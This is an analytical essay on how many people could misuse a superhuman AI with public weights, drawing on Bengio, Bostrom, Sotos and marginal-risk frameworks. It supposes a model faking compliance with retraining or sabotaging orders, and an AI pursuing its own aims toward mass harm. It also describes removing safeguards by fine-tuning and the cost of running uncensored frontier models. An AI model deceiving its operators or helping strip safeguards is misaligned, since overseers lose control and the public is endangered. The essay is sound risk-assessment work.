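# How many people could misuse a superhuman AI whose weights are public

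## Why public weights might let anyone order mass harm

Misuse of open-weight artificial intelligence means deliberately causing harm with an AI model that anyone may download. It already happens on a small scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A more capable model could do more damage. The most extreme case is superhuman AI, a system that outperforms the best humans, either in one field, as chess programs have long done, or in nearly all. If a system superhuman in nearly all fields ran for anybody who had a copy, killing on the scale of a war might no longer require a state or an army. Whether people would gain that ability, and how many, depends first on what a developer hands over when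 it publishes a model.

### What a release hands over

The behaviour of a chatbot's model depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output fits its data and its trainers' feedback. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model and train it further. The recipe is the knowledge of algorithms, data and training procedure needed to produce such weights from scratch. Someone who has the weights pays only to run the model, without the expense of the full training run they would need if they had only the recipe.

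Many companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and let customers use them through a service. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download for free. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of calling such models "open source", because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. There are many arrangements between fully closed and fully open, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

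Making weights public matters because it weakens the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harm: trained refusals, filters and monitoring. On a company's server, these work together. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can no longer monitor its use because the conversations never reach the developer. Filters are separate programs, so the new owner can leave them off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove them. Researchers are working on models that resist this, with little success so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the protection.

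The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. That is true, but only one person needs the skill, since an altered copy can then spread to a large number of users, as Tse and colleagues point out. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

A developer also cannot take back a release of public weights, although it can always open a closed model later. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its closed model GPT-4o. It went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. If someone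 had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but every existing copy would have kept working. A corrected version would have helped only where people with the old one chose to install it.

Developers still publish weights, and they have serious reasons. Tse and colleagues list access for safety researchers, privacy for users who cannot send data abroad, adaptation to neglected languages and competition with a few large firms. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so they have a stake in the question. But few people dispute these benefits for today's models, and the disagreement is about what happens when models are much better.

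### Bengio's argument

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, set out the worry in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He describes several routes to catastrophe. The simplest, under the heading "Genocidal Humans", involves no accident and no malfunction. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Engineers can build an AI that is superhuman in nearly all fields.
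2. Its users can give it goals in plain language.
3. The recipe or the weights become public.
4. The necessary hardware is affordable.
5. Some people want mass death.
6. One success is enough.

If all six hold, somebody will sooner or later order mass death and get it.

Five of these are empirical claims that evidence could overturn. For the first, Bengio reasons that brains are biological machines, so nothing forbids a machine with human learning ability, and that such a machine would soon surpass humans because its copies could share what each had learned. This argument supports the possibility of such a machine but does not establish when it might arrive. Bengio later gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

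No open-weight model in October 2026 is superhuman in nearly all fields, but the best are strong in particular ones, including biology and computer security. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. In computer security, defenders run open-weight models on their own machines to look for software flaws. The abilities of AI in general are very uneven. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, systems complete a variety of software tasks with little supervision, but they become less reliable as a project acquires more steps and remain limited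 in physical tasks. Those findings date from early 2026 and go out of date quickly. Open-weight models also trail closed ones, and Casper and colleagues, using estimates from 2025, put this open-weight lag at 6 to 12 months.

When Bengio wrote, the ability to state goals in plain language was still a forecast, but most people now use these systems that way. A developer can choose whether to publish the weights, though theft or a rival's independent discovery can take that choice away. The recipe for building a superhuman AI is harder to contain, and Bengio thinks someone will eventually discover it.

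Bengio relied on hardware prices falling. For now, the evidence is against the claim that anyone could misuse such a model. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. When Bengio asked experts for the odds of superhuman AI within ten years, he specified a cost that a midsize company could afford. That would put it within reach of a great many companies, but not most individuals.

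Bengio lists hatred, rage at injustice, religious cults, sociopathy and psychosis as motives for mass harm. He grants that the conditions that produce mass violence are somewhat rare, but argues that people with these motives have mostly lacked the means until now. Chaos-GPT, a 2023 program whose maker instructed it to destroy humanity, is slight evidence that people are willing to type such an order. But the maker meant it as a joke, and the underlying model was nowhere near capable of carrying it out, so the example is little help in estimating how many people would give the same order to a system that could.

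The final step, that one success is enough, holds by definition if "success" means an event large enough to count as mass harm. But the definition does not show whether any single person's order could cause such an event. The same caution applies to Bengio's claim, in the more formal part of his essay, that a superintelligent goal-directed system is "potentially rogue" if its goals do not strictly include human well-being. He says this basically follows from his definitions. "Potentially rogue" means only that the system *could* behave catastrophically, so the claim does not establish how likely that is.

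There is also a premise missing from the list, namely that nobody stops the attempt. Bengio supplied it in his follow-up, as part of a poll for experts. He asks for four probabilities:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, we know how to build a superhuman AI at a midsize company's price.
- P<sub>B</sub>: given that, someone deliberately instructs one to do something catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub>: given the same, someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
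- P<sub>D</sub>: given such an instruction of either kind, existing defences protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions occurs, assuming they are independent. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2, or about 9.5 per cent. The formula is crude, especially about defence. If many people try, defences have to hold every time, and a single value for P<sub>D</sub> does not show how many attempts there are.

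Bengio adds in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of mass harm by almost as much, but this holds only if the expected number of orders to cause it was well below one to begin with. Suppose a billion people can use the system and one in a million of them would give the order. That makes 1,000 expected orders. Cutting access a thousandfold leaves one expected order, and so still about a 63 per cent chance that somebody gives it. Estimating how much restricting access would reduce the risk therefore requires a rough idea of how many people would misuse the system without the restriction.

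### Joy, Bostrom and the people who would do it

Versions of Bengio's argument predate chatbots. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy (2000) argued that the weapons of the twentieth century needed rare raw materials, protected information or large-scale activity, while the new technologies would need only knowledge, and some of their products could copy themselves. He called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared the "empowerment of extreme individuals".

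Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski had a motive to kill but poor means, and Joy wrote that we are lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy proposed relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies at all. His precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which he attributed to the realisation that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to duplicate. Much the same is true of large models, which are hard to train but whose weights are easy to copy.

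Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, gave the idea a more exact form in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. In this "easy nukes" world, secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the method, and confiscation fails because the materials are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious then destroy many cities.

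Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if doing so did them great harm. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", which he defines by limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide diversity of motives. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

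Two of Bostrom's variations on the thought experiment bear on the premise that one success is enough. In the first, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear device. That would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that it amounts to a civilisational vulnerability. In the second, the same team spends the same year producing a biological agent that kills billions with a single release. Civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The work is equally difficult in both cases, but the number of willing people needed to destroy civilisation falls from hundreds to one.

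Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, but he offers no data for the figure. He also thinks that halving the residual would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing people a given technology would require, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number required could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, that reduction changes the outcome in about 10 per cent of cases; across six orders, it does so in about 5 per cent. The conclusion depends on that even spread, and someone who knew more about a particular threat could reach a quite different one.

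In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He says he has yet to see anyone produce a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that very unlikely extreme cases are a bad guide to policy. The missing trend is a fair objection to Joy, who said that the empowerment of individuals was already close. It is a weaker objection to Bengio, because his argument is about a machine that does not exist yet, and no record of past attacks could include its effect. Still, anyone who expects a break with the record should explain why it will happen.

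*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives part of the explanation. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and the idea of setting the planet's surface alight would strike them as absurd. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them can do it with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen concludes that dangerous weapons seldom turn up by chance and instead come from better understanding, which directs the search. A superhuman AI would be such an improvement in understanding, and if its weights were public, the ability to direct it would be public too.

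Nielsen also describes the opposite possibility, a "Friendly World" in which it is extremely unlikely that any attainable set of capabilities makes the end of civilisation near-inevitable. People who disagree about public weights often seem to disagree about whether we live in such a world, even if they don't put it that way. In a Friendly World, a superhuman model ordered to end civilisation could look for an easy way and find none, so the order would fail however many people gave it. Smaller atrocities that kill thousands might still be quite possible.

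### Advice, action and aims of its own

"Ordering" mass harm can mean at least three things. The general argument tends to conflate them, but they imply very different numbers of dangerous people.

If a model only gives advice, the person must still find the money, obtain materials, do the physical work, keep the plan secret and stay motivated. Even perfect advice would remove only the obstacle of ignorance. Joy's claim that knowledge alone is sufficient assumes the other obstacles are minor. If they aren't, the people to worry about are those who were already nearly able to cause mass harm, and there are not many of them.

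Alternatively, the model may carry out the task itself. Bengio notes that in 2023 it took little to turn ChatGPT, which only answered, into a system that acted. A program called Auto-GPT ran the model in a loop and had it pursue a goal step by step. Such a system writes and runs code by itself. For physical work, Bengio suggests, it could manipulate or pay people, and organised criminals would probably do well-paid jobs without knowing that their client was a machine. The person behind the attempt then needs only a computer and a one-sentence instruction. Only in this case is the phrase "anyone able to run it" close to literally true, because a lack of skill or patience no longer rules anyone out.

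In the remaining case, someone starts the system for an ordinary purpose and it comes to pursue aims of its own. In Bengio's example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that decimates the human population because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. This case doesn't require anyone to want mass death, so the relevant number is everyone who might run the system carelessly, a far larger group than the malicious.

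Researchers disagree about whether public weights make this last case worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release aggravates it. That is a reasonable reading of experience with present models, and a closed system can go wrong in the same way. But the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* argues that when thousands or millions of people alter the code and the instructions, some variant is more likely to be dangerous. This reasoning doesn't depend on evidence from present models, and it seems sound as far as it goes. It concerns accidents, though, which have to be kept separate from a count of people who would *try* to cause mass harm.

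### Whether it would obey

All this assumes that the AI does what it is told. A system that understood ethics better than any human might refuse to help a murderer. Bengio answers that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, and that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning systems, which is how the same method can produce a system whose only goal is to win at Go.

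Suppose the developer does succeed, and releases a superhuman model with thoroughly decent values. Those values are in the weights, which every recipient can keep training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim of tamper resistance is to make undoing them laborious enough. Someone working from the recipe wouldn't need to undo anything, because they would have chosen the training from the start.

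A superhuman model might conceivably resist by pretending to comply with retraining, or by accepting an order and deliberately botching it, and a person much less clever than the model might not notice. No one can test this because no such model exists yet. The holder of the weights has a large advantage, though, because they can keep a copy of the original model. If retraining fails, they can start again from that copy and lose only computing time. A developer who relied on this kind of resistance would also be releasing a model that deceives its operators, which would be undesirable in any other setting.

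Casper and colleagues report that models tend to stay harmless under tampering for longer when developers filter an entire scientific domain out of the training data than when they filter out only bad attitudes, such as toxicity. This is encouraging for models with a limited range, but a system superhuman in nearly all fields is a harder case. Models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered hints in their data, so such a system might reconstruct much of what its developers left out.

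## Setting up the estimate: what to count and against what

Suppose that a released model does obey, at least once somebody has retrained it. How often mass harm would follow then depends on three quantities:

- Access (A) is the number of people or groups able to run the model without effective safeguards.
- The attempt rate (w) is the share of those with access who would try to cause mass harm in a given year.
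- The success chance (s) is the probability that one attempt causes mass harm, given the model's help and society's defences.

A × w is the number of attempts a year, so

expected successful attacks a year = A × w × s.

Over T years, the chance of at least one success is

1 − exp(−A × w × s × T),

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The reason is that each actor has a chance w × s of succeeding in any one year. The chance that nobody succeeds in T years is therefore (1 − w × s) multiplied by itself A × T times, which is very close to exp(−A × w × s × T) when w × s is small. This assumes that people act independently and that the three factors stay constant.

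If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass harm over the whole period, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 actors, 9.5 per cent with 100,000, 63 per cent with a million, and nearly 100 per cent with ten million. A developer who thought only about the typical user would see no difference between these cases, because each individual is equally dangerous in all of them.

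Which formula matters more depends on how much harm each attack would do. A thousandfold cut in access, like the one Bengio mentions, reduces the expected number of attacks a thousandfold, even where at least one remains likely. That is an enormous improvement if each attack would kill a few hundred people, but a much smaller one if the first attack would end civilisation.

### One harm at a time

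Nobody can usefully estimate "mass harm" in general, because all three factors depend on the harm in question. The threshold alone makes a large difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Bostrom's threshold for devastation was the death of 15 per cent of humanity. An attempt could have a fair chance of reaching the threshold in these laws and almost no chance of reaching Bostrom's.

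The method of attack matters just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have access to a model. Each year, one in a thousand would try to cripple an essential service by hacking, and one attempt in 100,000 would cause mass harm, which makes 0.01 such events a year. One person in ten million would try a biological attack each year, with a one-in-ten chance of success, which adds another 0.01. The correct total is therefore 0.02 events a year. Lumping the two methods together would mean multiplying about 1,000 attempts by the average of the two success rates, about 5 per cent, and wrongly predicting 50 events a year.

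The same mistake can occur within a single kind of harm if the people most willing to attempt it are the least able. Multiplying the factors separately for each group and then adding the results avoids this. Doing so is especially important for public weights because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one release reaches every type of actor at once, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's.

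Existing risk models divide the problem up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats even cyberattacks as a set of separate scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. If an attack has several stages and all of them must work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Five stages at 50 per cent give about 3 per cent, while five at 80 per cent give 33 per cent, so moderate help at every stage can make an attempt about ten times as likely to succeed.

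Anterola and colleagues then apply a multiplier for the type of release. It is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's service, lower when access is restricted, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. A single multiplier is convenient, but it does not show whether a release adds people, attempts or successes. This matters because a control that reduces one of these may not reduce the others.

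They offer illustrative numbers for hacking but none for biology, where they find the evidence too thin. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the London research group GovAI, does use a simple model for biology, drawing on historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events. A very wide range seems better than no number, since developers will decide whether to release their models either way.

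### Sotos's civilisations

John Sotos (2017), a physician with the California National Guard, used nearly the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to ask how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. His immediate question was why nobody has detected another civilisation in the galaxy, but he also applied the model to Earth.

It has two parameters. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is

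(1 − P)<sup>E × y</sup>,

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. E × P does the work of A × w × s. Sotos counts only entities that have everything they need, including a way past society's defences, and he assumes that the weapon never fails. A person with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success would therefore count as a hundredth of an entity.

Sotos sets E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival of 1,000 years, each leader's chance of starting a nuclear war can be no more than 0.035 per cent a year. With 10,000 entities and a P of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1 per cent within the first ten years. With a million entities, P would have to be below one in a billion for the median to exceed 700 years, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

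These figures hold E constant. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190. The number of people able to run a given public model could easily grow faster than that as hardware prices fall.

His value for E is much less certain than the algebra. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million author names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more publications. He concedes that far fewer people were engineering organisms. The 10,000 in his example is a guess at what a few further innovations could do, so his prediction that humanity has decades to centuries left is no more reliable than that guess.

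Sotos also describes his survival times as a best case for a given average P, on the grounds that any spread around the average would shorten them. That is true if the spread comes from some people being more dangerous than others, but false if it comes from uncertainty about all of them together. If one attack is expected, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If the method is equally likely to be nearly hopeless (0.01 expected attacks) or quite easy (1.99), the average is still one, but the chance of at least one drops to about 44 per cent. Public weights could well produce this sort of uncertainty, because many people would be getting similar plans from the same model, and a flaw in the plan would defeat most of them.

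On the other side, he points out that somebody might acquire the skills *in order to* end civilisation, in which case E and P are not independent. Similarly, w has to describe the people who would have access, who may not resemble the general public. Most people who go to the trouble of running a model without safeguards will have harmless reasons, but the few who want to cause mass harm have a strong reason to run one too.

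### People who already have the skills

An estimate of what a release adds has to start from what people could do without it. For biology, one starting point is MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates worldwide had the skills for the most straightforward of the relevant laboratory work. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years. Esvelt reckoned that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had comparable skills, which brings the American total to 10,000, and that the United States trains about a third of such scientists worldwide.

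This count is rough because it includes people who have retired or left science and omits skilled people without doctorates. Sotos's figure of 180,000 is six times as high, mainly because publishing five papers that involve genetic techniques is a looser test. Neither figure is the number of people who could have caused a pandemic. Esvelt thought skill alone was not enough in 2022 because essential knowledge was still missing.

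The count is still useful, because it separates two things a model might do. It might help the 30,000, who are already most of the way there, or it might bring a much larger group up to something like their level. Suppose that one in a million of the 30,000 would make an attempt each year, with a 1 per cent chance of success. That gives 0.0003 expected attacks a year. If a release gave three million other people a success chance of 0.1 per cent, and they were equally inclined to try, they would add 0.003. Each newcomer would be only a tenth as likely to succeed as an expert, yet together they would add ten times the original risk. (Again, all the numbers except the 30,000 are invented.)

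### Marginal risk

What a release adds, beyond what people could do without it, is its marginal risk. With the subscript 1 for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it, this is

A<sub>1</sub> × w<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub> × w<sub>0</sub> × s<sub>0</sub>.

In the second term, A<sub>0</sub> counts the people who could attempt the harm by other means. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the difference:

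1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models.
3. Establish the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

People most often skip the second and third steps. It is easy to show that a model gives accurate answers about something dangerous, but this is little evidence of marginal risk if the same answers are in an encyclopedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that those six studies were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though this did not make them wrong.

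They also worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexualised fake images of real people, because fine-tuned open-weight models made such images much easier to produce and plausible defences looked hard. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They made this second assessment in early 2024, assuming that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 Anterola and colleagues could cite tests of AI agents on a simulated corporate network attack with 32 steps, so the assessment needs to be redone.

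As its inventors acknowledge, the framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of. The second limit is serious for a system that is superhuman in nearly all fields, because it might find methods that nobody has listed. Even for present models, Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

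### What belongs in the comparison

The estimate starts with what people could do without the AI, using search engines, textbooks, existing software and help from people with the relevant training. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates this baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review before considering language models. The results can be very imprecise. Anterola and colleagues put the damage from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. An extra $25 billion a year would be small compared with that uncertainty. It would also be an increase of only 5 per cent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because the same percentage can represent very different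 amounts of harm, as with a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks and a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The estimate should compare open weights with closed models as they are actually safeguarded. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users sometimes get around its protections. If a determined person can already get the same help from a chatbot, publishing weights of equal ability adds less risk than it seems to, although the chatbot's operator might still notice that person and close the account.

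Older open-weight models also belong in the baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release, compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as well as with closed models. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other three open-weight models for misuse. Someone who did might get more harmful help from them, so the study may have set the baseline too low and made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

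However, a new model can still add marginal risk when a similar one is already in circulation. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for the marginal risk to be zero: would-be attackers must know that the older model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

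Stolen weights are hard to count because their effect depends on what the thief does with them. A government that steals a model and keeps it secret adds one actor to A<sub>0</sub>, perhaps a very capable one. A thief who posts the weights online produces nearly the same A as a deliberate release. If there were a 10 per cent chance of such a leak within a year, a developer who published the weights today would be responsible for roughly 90 per cent of that year's added risk. The possibility of theft is therefore a reason to discount the marginal risk slightly, but it is a much stronger reason to improve security.

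### When the baseline moves

Many people object that comparing each release with the tools of its day understates the combined effect of a series of releases. If every release raises the expected number of attacks by 10 per cent, twenty of them raise it almost sevenfold, though none looks much worse than the one before. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it especially bad for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models used to justify later ones. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also use different baselines, and shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected.

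The reply is that subtraction works well with a better baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow hypothetical baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Comparing the twentieth release with the pre-AI baseline shows the whole sevenfold increase. The first *International AI Safety Report* adds that companies or regulators should set a tolerable level of risk beforehand, so that the total can be compared with it.

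This answers most of the objection, but the post-AI comparison is still useful. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to know what that decision would change, and if an equally capable model is already public, withholding the new one may change little. The pre-AI comparison helps judge whether the overall level has become intolerable. An estimate should report both, because a release can look harmless by the post-AI comparison while the total is already far too high.

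Marginal risk is harder to assess when several developers act at about the same time. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Similarly, if two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, each can claim that its release has a marginal risk near zero, and neither release seems to account for the harm. It makes sense to assess such releases together.

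Developers also respond to each other. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of those frameworks let a company weaken its protections if a rival released a similar model with fewer protections. One release can therefore make the next easier to justify, so a full account of the first release's marginal risk would include part of the risk from the releases that follow.

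## Counting who can obtain and run a released model

Access (A) is probably the easiest of the three factors to estimate, because there is public evidence about files, chips and rental prices. Billions of people have an internet connection and could download an open-weight model, but almost nobody owns a machine that can run the best ones. People can rent such a machine, though, or use a copy that somebody else runs.

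Download counts are a poor substitute for working through these steps. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing AI models. At the end of April 2026, its page for *Kimi K2.5*, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, showed a count of 5.35 million where the site normally gives recent downloads. The model has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 550 gigabytes (GB), so very few of those downloads can have been separate people running the model at home. Automated systems often inflate the count by downloading the same files repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once can offer it to thousands of customers.

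Safeguards are not much of an obstacle either, since copies altered to remove them are easy to make and share. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 such models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, and nobody knows how many people use them.

### Renting a machine for Kimi K3

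Moonshot published the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Runpod, a company that rents out AI hardware, the files use about 4.49 bits per parameter on average. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the memory needed is

2.8 trillion × 4.49 / 8 ≈ 1.57 trillion bytes,

or roughly 1,570 GB. (The actual files come to 1,561 GB.) That is about a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. The model uses only a small part of itself for each token, meaning each word or fragment of a word that it reads or writes. But the part it uses keeps changing, so to run at a good speed it needs all of its weights in fast memory.

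Kimi K3 usually runs on a server with several GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, enough to hold the model with some room for the text it is working on. With the older B200, the minimum is 16 chips. Hyperstack, a rental company, got K3 running on 32 H100s, a still older type, for $64 an hour.

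Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for the eight B300s, and someone starting from an empty account needs about an hour to download the model and start it. Elsewhere, the cheapest B300 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* cost $3.51 an hour in early September 2026, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied market price of $10.85 in late November. At those prices, eight chips would cost from about $28 to $87 an hour.

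At Runpod's price, a six-hour session, including the hour of setup, costs about $430. Most adults in rich countries could find that sum if they badly wanted to, as could many people elsewhere, so a reasonable guess is several hundred million people. Running the same server nonstop for a year would cost $630,000, which perhaps a few million people and organisations could afford. These guesses could be off by a factor of ten or more, but they show that A depends heavily on how long someone needs the model.

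They also count everyone who *could* rent a server, though there are not enough chips for them all to do it at once. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report on Nvidia's November earnings call, quotes the company's finance chief as saying that cloud providers' Nvidia hardware was already fully in use. This shortage does little to reduce misuse. If a hundred people worldwide wanted to run K3 for a mass attack, they would need a hundred servers and would only have to outbid a few ordinary customers for them.

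Tse and colleagues think misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That therefore seems right for anyone who has to retrain K3 or run it continuously, but wrong for someone who can download an altered copy and needs it only for an evening.

A B300 rack system costs about $600,000 to buy internationally, according to ITHome, which cites the *Financial Times*. In China the same system reportedly cost 18.5 million yuan, more than four times as much, so the number of potential owners also depends on where people live. Cheaper hardware may also work. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running K3 on second-hand servers with ordinary memory instead of a GPU cluster costing over $100,000. Runpod mentions a heavily compressed version of 594 GB, which would make this easier, though compression that severe usually makes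 a model worse. Such a machine would be slow, but a person who needs only one good plan can wait a few days for it.

Bengio's argument assumed that hardware would get cheaper, but in 2026 the rental price of the best chips rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that B200 rents rose 120 per cent between January and October. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But each new chip does more work, and programmers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Nvidia's finance chief said the price of AI output, per token, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. So renting a private server became more expensive even as answers from a shared one became cheaper.

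### Using someone else's copy

Runpod also runs a shared copy of K3 that customers can use for cents per prompt, without setting up a server. Other companies can do the same with any open-weight model if its licence allows it. At that price, users mainly need an internet connection and a way to pay, and at least a billion people have both.

A counts only people who can run the model without effective safeguards, so whether these people belong in it depends on the host. A host can monitor conversations, add filters and close accounts, much as the original developer could. Runpod's shared copy does not allow fine-tuning, so its customers have to accept whatever refusals Moonshot trained into the model.

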